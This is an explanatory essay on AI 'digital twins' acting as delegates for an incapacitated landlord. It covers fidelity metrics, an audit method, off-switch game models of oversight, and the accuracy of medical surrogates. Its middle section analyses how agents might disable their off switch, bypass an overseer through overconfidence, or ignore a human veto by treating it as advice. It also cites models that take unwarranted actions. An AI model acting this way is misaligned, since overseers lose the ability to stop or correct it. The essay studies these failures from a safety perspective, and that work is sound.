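High accuracy does not show that a model has captured anything about individuals. If 80 of 100 people say yes to a question, a model that always predicts yes is right 80% of the time without using any information about the individuals. If people repeat their own answers 90% of the time, the model's normalised accuracy is 89% (80 divided by 90).

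Correlation across people exposes the problem. For one question, it measures whether the people with higher answers also have replicas with higher answers:

r = Σ(ŷᵢ − mean ŷ)(yᵢ − mean y) / √[Σ(ŷᵢ − mean ŷ)² × Σ(yᵢ − mean y)²]

The correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that the replicas' answers have no linear relationship to the people's. The model that always predicts "yes" has no variation in its answers, so its correlation is undefined, and researchers usually count it as 0. A second model might predict "no" for 20 of the 100 people and be right about 10 of them. It would also miss 10 people who said no, so it would make 20 mistakes and again be 80% accurate. But its correlation would be 0.375, because half of the people it predicted "no" for did say no, compared with a fifth of the whole group.

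Accuracy and correlation also diverge in real results. On a survey question about whether men are better suited to politics than women, the replicas built by Park and colleagues were 78% accurate, but the correlation was only 0.28. On a question about government spending to improve conditions for Black Americans, accuracy was lower, at 64%, but the correlation was 0.67, so the replicas' answers gave much more information about which people held which views.

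Correlation also misses some errors, since a replica that rates everything one point too high can still have a perfect score. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two people who rate their lack of control over their lives as 2 and 4 out of 7. If their replicas answer 3 and 3, each is off by one point and the difference between the people disappears. If the replicas answer 3 and 5, each is still off by one point, but they rank the two people correctly. A correct ranking is useful to a company looking for its keenest customers. Ana's agent, however, has to predict whether she would waive the debt, not just whether she is more lenient than her neighbour.

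Some studies instead calculate the correlation across many questions for one person. This usually gives higher correlations, partly because some statements are popular with nearly everyone. For example, a replica that rates clean water above higher taxes will agree with most people as well as with Ana.

### What the studies found

A 2024 study by Park and colleagues made digital twins popular. Their replicas reproduced people's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American opinion survey, 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. Replicas given only demographic facts scored about 70%. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) stresses that 85% is a normalised figure, easily mistaken for raw agreement, and that it covers questionnaires and set tasks, not how closely a replica resembles the person in conversation or over the years.

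Peng and colleagues then ran a much harder test. They invited participants from the Twin-2K-500 panel back for 19 new studies, on subjects from hiring algorithms to sharing misinformation, and registered their measures in advance. The studies covered 164 outcomes, and 1,784 people took part. GPT-4.1 answered the same questions as each person, using that person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions. For comparison, it also answered with only 14 demographic facts about the person, and again with no personal information.

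| Source of the answers | Average accuracy | Average correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Random guesses | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| GPT-4.1 with no personal information | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| GPT-4.1 with 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| GPT-4.1 with more than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Most of the accuracy came from the model's general knowledge of people. Hundreds of personal answers added 0.014 to it, and the difference from demographic facts alone was within the range of chance. The correlation did improve, but only to 0.197. (It was above zero even without personal information because some participants saw different versions of a question.)

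Peng and colleagues also found that the replicas' answers varied less than people's in 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, the replicas' answers were closer to those of the model without personal information than to those of the people they represented. The replicas were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. This matters for delegation because unusual people most need a personal agent but are likely to get a worse one.

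The replicas were also too knowledgeable and too rational. In the earlier tests by Toubia and colleagues, 98.8% of them knew how many African countries belong to the United Nations. About 45% of people refused an imaginary vaccine that carried a 5% risk of death but prevented a flu with a 10% risk, while only 4% of their replicas did. Someone who wants good advice may welcome that difference, but it is a failure if the aim is substituted judgment. The same problem is more serious in tools that predict patients' treatment choices.

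A better language model alone may not reduce these failures much, because the 500 questions apparently contain limited information about these outcomes. Peng and colleagues tried several models, including GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Pro, and no version had a correlation above 0.232. They also trained a conventional statistical model on the same personal data, along with up to 650 other people's answers to the question it had to predict. Even with those extra answers, its correlation stayed below 0.29.

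Newer models performed about as well in the 2026 follow-ups. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) tested several of them on the original Twin-2K-500 tasks and found accuracy between 67.8% and 72.0%. Most correlations for individual questions were below 0.30, and in about half of the tasks they were no higher than random answers could produce. For predicting personality, a selection of relevant facts worked nearly as well as everything known about the person, while demographic facts worked much worse. For Ana, a few dozen decisions about tenants may be more useful than a thousand unrelated emails.

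Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, show that a set of replicas can look convincing without capturing anything about individuals. They re-examined 12 classic experiments in the Twin-2K-500 data, each of which gave two groups of people different versions of a problem. In one experiment, changing whether the wording stressed gains or losses shifted the replicas' answers by roughly as much as the people's. But once Wang and colleagues subtracted each version's average answer, the correlation between the replicas' answers and the people's was 0.003. The median correlation across the 12 experiments was 0.028.

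They then chose an easier test, a study of how 1,056 American Democrats and Republicans see each other, where knowing a person's party should help. GPT-5.4 did best, with an average correlation of 0.222, compared with 0.190 for the older GPT-4.1-mini. The newer of two Qwen models came closer than its predecessor to the human averages, but its correlation fell slightly, from 0.195 to 0.187. So a model can get better at predicting groups without getting better at predicting their members. None of these studies tested the newest frontier models, which may do better.

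The German study is the main reason for optimism. Kinzinger and Hartmann built replicas of 500 people and tested them on 183 questions kept out of the profiles. Gemma 4 had the best accuracy, 78.8%, and Qwen 3 had the best correlation, 0.590, three times the figure in the Funhouse Mirrors study. Without personal information, Qwen 3 was only 65–66% accurate, so the records clearly helped here. Adding more records also helped, although the last quarter of the profile questions made little difference.

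The kind of question probably explains much of the difference. Kinzinger and Hartmann randomly split one survey's questions between the profile and the test. They removed near-duplicates, but both sets still covered the same jobs, homes and family histories. Only about seven of the 183 test questions concerned attitudes, values or personality. A person's other answers are a better guide to whether she rents her home than to whether she would forgive a debt. Ana's agent will have to answer both kinds of question, and a single average accuracy score would hide the difference between them.

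*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, November 2026) showed how much an average can hide. GPT-4 and three small open models read the Facebook posts of 125 people who had also completed a personality test, then filled in a 60-question personality test as if they were each person in turn. The researchers compared the results with each person's real scores, on a scale from 1 to 5. They also had the models fill in the test without any posts, and drew random scores from the known distribution of scores in a large population.

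For openness to new experience, GPT-4 was off by 0.50 points on average when it answered one question at a time, while the random draws were off by 0.68. Two of the small models were off by only 0.47 without reading any posts, so GPT-4's advantage over the random draws may not have come from reading them. GPT-4 was off by about 0.2 points for the most open quarter of people and about 1.1 for the least open quarter. A model that rates everyone as fairly open will produce this pattern, because most people in the sample were. Giving the models more of a person's posts did not reliably reduce the error.

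A low average error therefore does not prove that a model behaves like the particular person it represents. The sample was small and the models were old, so the exact errors may not apply to current systems. The problem with relying on average error still applies, because it comes from the measure rather than the models. Any test of a replica needs to compare it with a system that knows nothing about the person, and to report results separately for people or decisions that are far from average.

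### Conversing like a person and judging like one

All of these tests used questionnaires. A delegate also has to meet new people and decide what to do about them. Ana's agent might interview three possible tenants and have to judge which of them she would have trusted.

Ye and colleagues separated these two abilities. They used recordings of video calls in which strangers talked for at least 25 minutes and then rated how much they liked each other, from 1 to 7. They tested 355 pairs of callers, with no person in more than one pair. For each pair, they used the open model Qwen3.8-27B to build a replica of each person from that person's other calls. Then they had the two replicas hold a conversation and asked each how much it liked its partner. They used the real call between the two people only to check the result.

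The simulated conversations were surprisingly informative. The replicas' ratings correlated with how much the real pairs liked each other at 0.277, only a little below the 0.321 found when the same model read the real conversations. To check that the conversation itself mattered, Ye and colleagues swapped in one between a different pair, and the correlation disappeared.

The replicas were much worse at reproducing an individual's judgment, even when they read the transcript of the real call. In effect, they had to pick which of the two people had liked the other more, and they were right in 53–54% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Predictions based only on how generously each person had rated earlier partners were right in 56%. The replicas also rated partners too harshly, giving about 4.4 on average, while people gave 6.0.

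When Ye and colleagues told a replica its owner's average past rating, its scores rose to 5.7, mostly because its ratings stayed close to that average. After they gave it someone else's average instead, the correlation between its ratings and its owner's real ratings dropped to 0.005. Similarly, an agent that reads "Ana usually accepts instalments" might offer instalments to everyone, including the tenant she would have refused.

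Ye and colleagues tried to make the replicas sound more like their owners by steering the model and by fine-tuning a small add-on to it on participants' speech. Neither method improved results in the test they had planned in advance. In a second, exploratory round, the correlation fell from 0.277 to 0.129 with the add-on and to 0.004 with steering. With the add-on, replicas repeated whole sentences in 74% of conversations, compared with 6% for the basic version.

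Learning from past judgments was more promising. Ye and colleagues trained a small statistical model on other real calls to combine the replica's impressions with its owner's personality scores and rating history. For individual ratings, this raised the correlation from 0.204 to 0.260, although the margin of error just included no improvement. Each person in the test had only one to three past ratings to learn from, and liking a stranger after one chat is very different from choosing a tenant. Still, the results suggest that collecting Ana's decisions would help a delegate more than imitating her voice. Her brother might trust the agent more if it wrote exactly as she did, even if it didn't predict her decisions any better.

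### The dispute over the phrase "digital twin"

The term "digital twin" comes from engineering, where it means a computer model of a physical object, such as a turbine, that is updated with sensor data. Annoni and colleagues argue that applying the term to language models gives them unwarranted scientific authority. They worry most about grieving families and patients who expect to lose the ability to decide for themselves, because these people may trust a product that claims to preserve someone's essence.

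They consider three meanings of the phrase. On the *behaviourist* reading, which is the most charitable, a twin only has to give answers that the person, or someone who knows them well, would recognise as theirs. The *representational* reading also requires access to the memories and experiences that shaped the person, and consistent behaviour in every part of life. A model given only Derek Parfit's philosophical works, for example, would have no information about his passion for photography. The *phenomenal* reading requires conscious experience like the person's own.

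Annoni and colleagues conclude that current systems fail all three. Their main evidence on the behaviourist reading is an experiment with a model fine-tuned on the writings of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Experts on his work and readers of a philosophy blog told the model's answers from Dennett's more often than chance would predict.

Nobody should expect a digital twin to be a perfect copy of a person. Identical twins differ too, and people do not match their own answers when asked again two weeks later. Kinzinger and Hartmann say that every digital twin is "by design a lossy representation" and only has to be close enough to be useful. By that standard, the term "digital twin" is no worse than calling the heart a pump, and each system should be judged by how close it comes for a given purpose.

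This reply works well for market research, where a company averages over thousands of replicas and mistakes about individuals may partly cancel out. It works less well for Ana, because a mistake about her has nothing to offset it. The engineering sense of the phrase doesn't fit her case either. A turbine's twin stays accurate because data keep arriving, but Ana's data stop with the accident, just when she needs the replica. "Replica" is a safer word if it describes only what someone built a system to do, and its fidelity is tested separately.

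Asking friends and relatives whether they recognize the person is also a weak test of a delegate. They can tell whether a message sounds like Ana, but the video-call experiment suggests that a system can converse plausibly and still judge poorly on her behalf.

### An audit before absence

Ana can tell the agent when it is wrong about her, which nobody can do for her later. Suppose she tests it in the month between rewriting her page and the accident.

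Ana starts with 40 real decisions that she made herself in the past two years. She removes these decisions, and any messages that mention them, from everything the agent can see, so that it can't look up the answers. She then writes 20 new cases that resemble problems the agent may face. The agent answers all 60. Her notary locks its answers away before Ana answers the new cases, so that neither she nor the software company can adjust anything afterwards.

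Two weeks later, Ana answers the 20 new cases again without looking at her first answers. She gives the same answer on 18 of them, a consistency of 90%. If she had changed half of her answers, the cause would be the questions or her own uncertainty, and no agent could have predicted her well.

The agent matches her on 48 of the 60 cases, or 80%. That is 89% of her own consistency. But Ana also gives the cases to the same language model with no information about her and asks what a typical landlord would do. This population-average model matches her on 45. The comparison looks like this:

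| | Agent matches Ana | Agent does not |
|---|---|---|
| Typical landlord matches Ana (45 cases) | 42 | 3 |
| Typical landlord does not (15 cases) | 6 | 9 |

Ana most needs an agent of her own in the 15 cases in the second row, but the agent got only six of them right. It also made three mistakes that the average model avoided. If the two systems were equally good, a split at least as uneven as six to three would happen by chance about half the time. So despite the agent's 80% score, Ana has hardly any evidence that two years of records made it more faithful to her. She would need more cases, especially ones in which she disagrees with most landlords.

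Ana can't use correlation across people, because her agent models only one person. She can instead borrow a check from Ye and colleagues and replace her records with another landlord's. If the agent still matches her just as often, her records are not adding much.

High-stakes cases need a separate score. Suppose ten of the 60 cases concern evictions, large debts or the money for Ana's own care, and the agent gets four of them wrong, all about late rent. An overall score dominated by small repairs would hide this. With a separate score, Ana could see the problem and add a line about late rent to her page, or require the agent to ask her brother about such cases. She should also check whether the mistakes lean one way. Mistakes in both directions mean the agent is unreliable, but if it is always too strict with tenants, it may be following the model's general idea of a landlord.

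Finally, the notary seals a copy of the cases, Ana's answers, the agent's answers, the archive and the exact version and settings of the model. She also records a digital fingerprint of the files, a short code that would change if anyone edited them. Ana withholds another 20 answered cases from the agent so her brother can later check whether it still behaves as it did when she tested it, and whether a replacement model does at least as well.

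The audit can't show how faithful the agent would be in a situation Ana has never faced. Ana made all her real decisions while she was healthy, had money to spare and could change her mind a week later. Those decisions aren't enough to tell whether she would sell a flat to pay for an experimental treatment, or go on giving to charity while her brother lost his home. She can write down what she thinks she would want, which is better evidence than the agent's guess, but people are often wrong about how they would feel in circumstances they have never experienced.

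Success on familiar cases may not carry over to new ones either. Peng and colleagues found that replicas showed the human tendency to stick with a preselected option in a famous experiment but not in a new one, probably because the model's training data included descriptions of the famous one. Ana's agent may likewise do well on ordinary disputes with tenants because its training data contain many of them. Its score of 48 out of 60 would then be almost no help in predicting whether it will choose as she would have about the experimental treatment.

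## When to act, when to ask an overseer and when to do nothing

Ana's agent matched her choices in 48 of 60 test cases, but it cannot tell whether it would get a new case wrong. It can act anyway, ask her brother, or do nothing. A simple model from AI safety research shows how much Ana loses because the agent can no longer ask her.

### The value of a veto

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that aims to do what is best for a human but is unsure of U, the value to her of a particular action. The robot can act at once, switch itself off (which has a value of zero), or announce its plan and wait for her to let it proceed or switch it off. She knows U, so she lets it proceed only when U is positive.

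A robot with nobody to ask acts if the action's expected value, E[U], is above zero and otherwise does nothing, so its expected payoff is max(E[U], 0). A robot that waits for the human gets U when U is positive and zero when U is negative, so its expected payoff is E[max(U, 0)]. This is never smaller than max(E[U], 0), and it is larger whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

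Suppose Ana's page did not forbid selling a flat, and her agent is considering a sale to pay for rehabilitation. The agent estimates a 0.7 probability that she would have welcomed the sale, making it worth +10 to her, and a 0.3 probability that she would have hated it, making it worth −20.

With Ana's veto: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

With nobody to ask: max(0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20, 0) = 1

The agent has the same information and aims as before, but her absence lowers the score by six points because she is not there to stop bad sales. If the probability were 0.5 instead of 0.7, the agent alone would never sell, and her absence would lower the score by five points because of the good sales it missed. If the agent were certain and correct, her absence would not change the score.

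### An overseer who can be wrong

Ana's brother can hold the veto instead, but he has to guess what she would have wanted. If he judges correctly with probability q, he approves a good sale with probability q and a bad one with probability 1 − q. Asking him is then worth

0.7 × q × 10 − 0.3 × (1 − q) × 20 = 13q − 6

Selling without asking is worth 1, so asking is better when q, the chance that the overseer is right, is above 7/13, or about 0.54. Relatives correctly predict patients' treatment choices roughly two-thirds of the time, and asking an overseer who is right that often is worth about 2.67. Asking one who decides by tossing a coin is worth 0.5, which is less than selling without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that should not let a toddler switch it off on the way to preschool.

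A single accuracy figure doesn't show which mistakes an overseer makes. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) therefore uses separate accuracies for good and bad actions. If Ana's brother approves a share g of good sales and refuses a share b of bad ones, asking him is worth 7g + 6b − 6.

| Type of overseer | Good sales approved | Bad sales refused | Right overall | Value of asking |
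|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 100% | 0% | 70% | 1 |
| Errs equally both ways | 67% | 67% | 67% | 2.67 |
| Cautious | 50% | 100% | 65% | 3.5 |
| Refuses everything | 0% | 100% | 30% | 0 |

The overseer who approves everything is right most often, but asking him adds nothing. Asking the cautious overseer helps most, even though he is right slightly less often, because a bad sale does twice as much harm as a good sale does good. Because Ana's brother is her heir, his mistakes may lean towards refusing sales that would pay for her care. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a human who errs mainly when little is at stake, but someone who has never sold a flat may also err when the stakes are high.

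### Waiting for an answer

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models a person who is available in any given period with probability a, so the average wait is 1/a periods. If Ana's brother has a one-in-five chance of answering on any day, the agent waits five days on average. At q = 2/3, asking him gains 1.67 points over selling at once. Asking is no longer worthwhile if waiting loses more than about 0.33 points a day, for example because the buyer may withdraw.

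The agent can use the wait. In the model, it can send its question early, get on with work that does not depend on the answer, search old records, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer there. Once it has only the missing answer left to find, another search is worthwhile as long as

chance of success × (cost of the person's time + cost of one period's delay / a) > cost of the search

In one example, where the person is available half the time, the agent should stop after five failed searches. If the person were available only a tenth of the time, the same formula would give seven. The agent therefore has more reason to search Ana's old messages thoroughly when its overseer is slow to reply. But Wang, Liu and Wang assume that every answer is correct and eventually arrives. Ana's brother may never reply, and Ana herself is never available (a = 0).

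### When the agent trusts itself too much

These calculations assume that the agent aims at what Ana would want and has the right probabilities. They also treat the sale as a single decision and the overseer as the only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with another source of information might have reason to disable its off switch, learn what it needs from that source and then decide for itself.

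*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) shows that even a small chance of a mistaken answer can lead an agent to act without asking. In its example, an assistant is considering booking a hotel for Alice, and thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 90. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking Alice first is worth 40.5 if her answers are perfectly reliable. If there is more than about a 1.2% chance that her answer does not reflect what she wants, the assistant expects to do better by booking without asking.

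Overconfidence has the same effect. Suppose Ana's agent puts the probability that she would welcome the sale at 0.95, when the correct figure is 0.7. It would calculate that selling at once is worth 8.5 and asking is worth 10.5q − 1, so it would ask only an overseer who is right more than 90% of the time. It would therefore bypass a brother whose veto is well worth having. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise concludes that when a human is not fully rational, an agent will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain about what that human wants. Designers can't simply make the agent very uncertain, because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that too much uncertainty makes it less useful.

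Neth also distinguishes obeying an answer from treating it as advice. An agent that treats it as advice can ignore a refusal, so it loses nothing by asking, as long as asking itself has no downside. If Ana's brother were right 52% of the time, her agent would hear him refuse and sell anyway, since the sale would still have a positive expected value. If Ana wants him to have a real veto, the software must enforce his refusal, and the agent must not judge whether he is reliable enough to ask.

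Ana loses little by banning sales without approval. The agent expected to gain only one point by selling on its own, and if the true probability were 0.65 instead of 0.7, selling would lose half a point on average. But Ana's page forbids sales even with her brother's consent, so she also gives up the 2.67 points that asking him would be worth.

### Delegating every decision or only some

Ana had to decide in advance which kinds of decision to hand over. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) proves that a principal should delegate every possible decision only if the agent shares every strict preference between options that she would have if she knew exactly what it believes and values.

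This is demanding because a single disagreement violates it. Suppose the agent would insist on full rent in a case where Ana, even knowing all its beliefs, would prefer instalments. One of the possible decisions offers only those two options, and only in the circumstances where she and the agent disagree. Delegating that decision would make her worse off, so she should not delegate everything. The proof assumes that the range of possible decisions is wide enough to include such a decision. It also assumes that the agent is certain of its own beliefs and values, that it may break ties either way, and that both parties maximise expected value, which people and language models often fail to do.

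The standard is lower for a limited class of decisions. In one example, a principal thinks there is a 50% chance of rain, and someone will offer her a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains, at a price she does not yet know. Her agent will estimate the chance of rain at either 60% or 40%. She knows these estimates are too timid, because it always rains when the estimate is 60% and never rains when it is 40%. If the ticket costs 50 cents, she would break even on average by deciding herself, while the agent would earn her 25 cents on average. If it costs 90 cents, the agent would turn it down, even when its estimate is 60% and she would buy the ticket if she knew that. But she would also turn it down if she were deciding by herself, so she loses nothing by delegating. She should let the agent handle all these bets, even though they would disagree about some of them.

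Delegation isn't worthwhile just because the task is narrow. In another example, Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8, which is worth 2 on average. Bob knows one amount that is not in the box, but his own payoff from opening it is either 4 higher or 3 lower than hers. If he decides for her whether to open it, her average payoff falls to 1.92. If he had shared her payoffs exactly, it would have risen to 2.33.

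For Ana, the result supports delegating by category. Small repairs suit delegation because they are frequent, mistakes do little harm, and she had two years to correct the agent's choices about them. Late rent is less suitable, because all four of the agent's mistakes in the high-stakes test cases involved it. Herrmann and colleagues note that learning by trial and error becomes less suitable as the stakes rise, and Ana had no opportunity to observe how the agent handled selling a flat.

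The theorem also compares the agent with a principal who could decide for herself, but while Ana is in a coma, the alternative is her brother or nobody. An agent that is not good enough to replace Ana may still be much better than having nobody to pay her bills.

### "When unsure, do nothing"

The off-switch game gives inaction a value of zero, which makes it look harmless. Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, gives inaction its own value. He describes LookOut, a program that read a user's email, estimated the probability that she wanted to schedule an appointment, and then did nothing, asked her or went ahead. Acting and not acting are equally good when that probability is

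p* = harm of acting wrongly / (harm of acting wrongly + harm of failing to act)

Above p*, the program should act. For the sale of Ana's flat, p* is 20/30, or 0.67, so the agent's 0.7 only just passes.

Suppose the yearly buildings insurance bill arrives in the fourth month of the coma. Ana's page does not mention insurance, the premium has risen by a third, and her brother does not answer. An agent that does nothing when unsure lets the cover lapse, and a fire could then use up the money for her care. Suppose also that the insurer refunds cancelled policies less a 30-euro fee, and that a month without cover is as bad for Ana as losing 300 euros. Then p* is 30/330, so the agent should pay if there is more than about a 9% chance that she would want the cover. She paid the bill in both previous years, which suggests the chance is higher than that.

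Under her instructions, the agent may only take actions it can undo until her brother replies. It can make this payment because the insurer gives refunds. If the insurer didn't, the same instruction would forbid the payment and the cover would lapse, even though a fire could then cause an uninsured loss that nobody could undo. A better rule compares the irreversible harm from acting with the irreversible harm from waiting.

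Often a smaller step avoids both. Horvitz recommends "doing less" but doing it correctly when a program is uncertain. When the boiler breaks and nobody answers, the agent can rent electric heaters for 200 euros, which is within the repair limit, and keep asking about the 2,400-euro replacement. Ana could replace her waiting rule with these:

1. Never sell, evict or borrow without the approval this page requires, however confident you are.
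2. For routine matters within the spending limits, act and keep a record, but only in areas where you passed my tests.
3. Otherwise, ask my brother at once. Tell him the deadline and what you will do if he does not answer. Search my records while you wait.
4. If the deadline is close, take the cheapest step within the limits that prevents lasting harm. Prefer one that you can undo.
5. If there is no such step, ask my notary. If she does not answer either, follow the default I have written for that kind of decision.

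The agent may not follow such rules reliably. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should act in one version of each task, but refuse or ask in the other because of a single change, such as a missing detail or a conflicting record. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both versions correctly in 59.5% of all pairs and 53.3% of pairs about high-stakes actions. Models held back no more reliably when a task would change something than when it only called for a report. Some cancelled a flight before noticing that the instructions for rebooking it were contradictory. Newer models may do better, but being good at completing tasks did not make these models good at holding back. The test also counts asking for clarification as a success, whereas Ana's agent still has to decide what to do if nobody replies.

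It is therefore safer to enforce the most important rules outside the model. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a checkpoint that stops an action before it takes effect. If a required detail is missing, the agent must ask for it. If the agent cannot confirm a fact, it may run one limited check before handing the matter to a person. Commitments that a written policy classes as major need explicit approval. In a preliminary test with 144 scenarios, such enforcement blocked 87.5–91% of hazardous actions and left 75–92% of authorised scenarios usable. At those rates, about one hazardous action in ten would still get through, so Ana's spending limits remain necessary. Some ordinary payments would also be held up until her brother replied.

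### The Agentic Oversight Index

An agent that asked Ana's brother about everything would save him no work, and he would probably stop reading its messages. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Avatar Intelligence*, propose a score that weighs an agent's usefulness against the work of overseeing it, called the Agentic Oversight Index:

AOI = U − λP

Here U measures the agent's net value over a set of tasks. It is the value delivered minus running costs, divided by a reference amount and compressed with tanh to between −1 and 1. P is the human work of overseeing the agent, divided by the work of doing the tasks without the agent. Oversight work covers how often people intervene, how long they supervise, how hard their decisions are and how much they have to audit. The weight λ sets how much each unit of P lowers the score.

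Suppose that while Ana was well, the agent's net value equalled the reference amount, so U was tanh(1), or 0.76. Reading the weekly summaries took her a fifth of the work of managing everything herself, so P was 0.2. With λ at 0.5, the index was 0.76 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.66. She does no oversight during the coma, so P falls to zero. If the agent's net value also falls by a fifth because nobody corrects its mistakes, U becomes tanh(0.8), and the index is still 0.66 because the drop in her oversight work offsets the lost value.

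Counting her brother's work in P fixes this, but each check he makes then lowers the score unless U reflects the harm it prevents. Wu and colleagues include the user's own perception in the value delivered, but Ana can't report hers.

The index also penalizes disasters too lightly. A loss of three times the reference amount gives a U of −0.995, and a loss ten times larger can lower it only to −1. P has no upper limit, so an agent can lose more points for contacting her brother too often than for ruining her financially.

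Wu and colleagues assume that users can always revise their goals and withdraw the agent's authority. That would be reasonable if Ana were only away on a trek. For a principal who never returns, it would be better to set a minimum amount of checking first and use the index only to compare agents that get at least that much. Ana's brother could then score the value the agent delivered against her directive and the test answers she withheld from it.

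## Predicting treatment choices for patients who have lost capacity

In the fifth month of the coma, Ana catches pneumonia, and her doctors need to know whether to put her on a ventilator if antibiotics fail. Her agent can't decide this because her page covers only the flats and her giving, so the doctors ask her brother. Hospitals often face this problem, and researchers have measured how accurately relatives predict what patients would choose.

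### Directives, substituted judgment and best interests

Between a quarter and a third of adults in hospital lack the capacity to make a key treatment decision when it comes up, according to studies cited in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026). A *surrogate*, usually a relative, then has to decide for them. The patient may have appointed this person in advance. If not, the law often assigns one using a ranked list of relationships.

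Surrogates and doctors are supposed to apply three widely accepted standards in order. If the patient decided the matter in advance, in a written directive or in a conversation about future care, they follow that decision. Otherwise they use substituted judgment, which means inferring what she would choose from her values and past choices. If nobody knows enough about her for that, they act in her best interests, which means choosing what would benefit her most by the standards of a reasonable person.

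Funer and Hempeler use an argument from the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock to explain why the directive comes first. A directive is good evidence of what someone wants, but it is also a decision. If Ana had written "no ventilator if I am unlikely to wake up", she would have made the decision herself. An email in which she called ventilators horrible would only help others guess what she would have decided.

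*Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates two parts of substituted judgment, the factual question of what the patient would have chosen and the moral claim that others should follow that choice. Better prediction can help only with the factual question.

### How often surrogates are right

Nobody can check a surrogate's answer with an unconscious patient, so researchers study patients who can still speak for themselves. They describe an imaginary illness, such as a stroke followed by months in a coma, and ask the patient whether she would want doctors to restart her heart. The surrogate separately predicts her answer. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) summarises a systematic review of 16 such studies, with 151 scenarios, 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, and 19,526 pairs of answers. Surrogates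 predicted the patient's answer correctly about 68% of the time.

*Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (Clayton, Supiano and colleagues, 2024), a later review of dementia research, found a similar median accuracy of 71%, with half the results between 64% and 75%. The lowest and highest results, 33% and 100%, both came from one experiment with only 14 pairs. In that experiment, all the surrogates who had watched a video of a patient with advanced dementia predicted correctly, compared with a third of those who had heard a description.

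In the 16 studies, surrogates chosen by patients predicted no better than next of kin, and discussing treatment beforehand did not improve predictions either. Some individual studies had different results. In one that Clayton and colleagues include, with 300 pairs of patients and surrogates, a detailed conversation about end-of-life care nearly doubled the odds of a correct prediction. In another study, with 2,750 pairs, conversations made surrogates less likely to be unsure but no less likely to be wrong.

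Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, that surrogates are "no more reliable than chance". They give no source for it, and they report in the same paper that surrogates are wrong in a third to a half of cases. The claim is wrong as a general statement, because only the worst end of that range equals chance on a yes-or-no question, and 68% accuracy across nearly 20,000 answers is well above it.

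Some surrogates do better than a coin toss but worse than a blanket assumption that every patient wants treatment. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* describes 200 patient-surrogate pairs who considered imaginary strokes. When the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, 195 patients wanted the drug. Surrogates were right 96% of the time, but predicting "yes" for every patient would have been right 97.5% of the time. Surrogates identified one of the five patients who refused the drug.

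Researchers correct for such lopsided answers with a statistic called kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Since 97.5% of patients and 97.5% of surrogates said yes, they would agree by chance 0.975² + 0.025² = 95.1% of the time. They actually agreed 96.0% of the time. Kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, is therefore (0.960 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951), or about 0.18. For a question about joining a certain kind of clinical trial, it was −0.02. Surrogates therefore do no better than chance on some decisions, but those decisions don't justify a claim about surrogates in general.

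Surrogates may make some of these errors even when they understand the patient. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that surrogates believed they should respect their partner's wishes but could not entirely set their own aside. Differences in how much risk each partner would accept may also explain some wrong answers. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites another study in which 78% of surrogates said they focused more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences. Ana's brother, for example, might choose the ventilator even though he knows she would have refused it.

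Patients also change their minds. Prince and colleagues cite a systematic review in which about 70% of patients' preferences for end-of-life care were stable over time. Someone who knew what Ana wanted three years ago could be wrong about what she would want now, and so could an old directive. Such changes didn't limit how accurate surrogates could be in the tests behind the 68% figure, because the surrogates were predicting answers given for the study, not years earlier.

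### Predicting from other people's choices

If a surrogate's knowledge of the patient adds so little, a computer might do as well using data on what most people want. Shalowitz and colleagues tested this idea with a very crude rule based on published surveys of Americans. It predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if she had at least a 1% chance of ending up able to reason, remember and communicate, and would otherwise refuse it. Many scenarios gave no percentages, so they predicted that the patient would want treatment if the prognosis was worded hopefully and refuse it if the wording was gloomy.

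The rule was right in 78.5% of cases and surrogates in 78.4% of the same cases, even though the rule used no information about the individual patient and the surrogates had known her for decades. Both figures are higher than 68%, probably because these scenarios were easier and mostly involved familiar conditions such as coma.

Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed the idea in 2014 as the *Patient Preference Predictor*. They suggested a large survey that would record people's age, religion, education, health, attitudes and experiences, along with the treatments they would want in various situations. The predictor would use the relationships between these characteristics and treatment choices to estimate the probability that a patient like Ana would want the ventilator.

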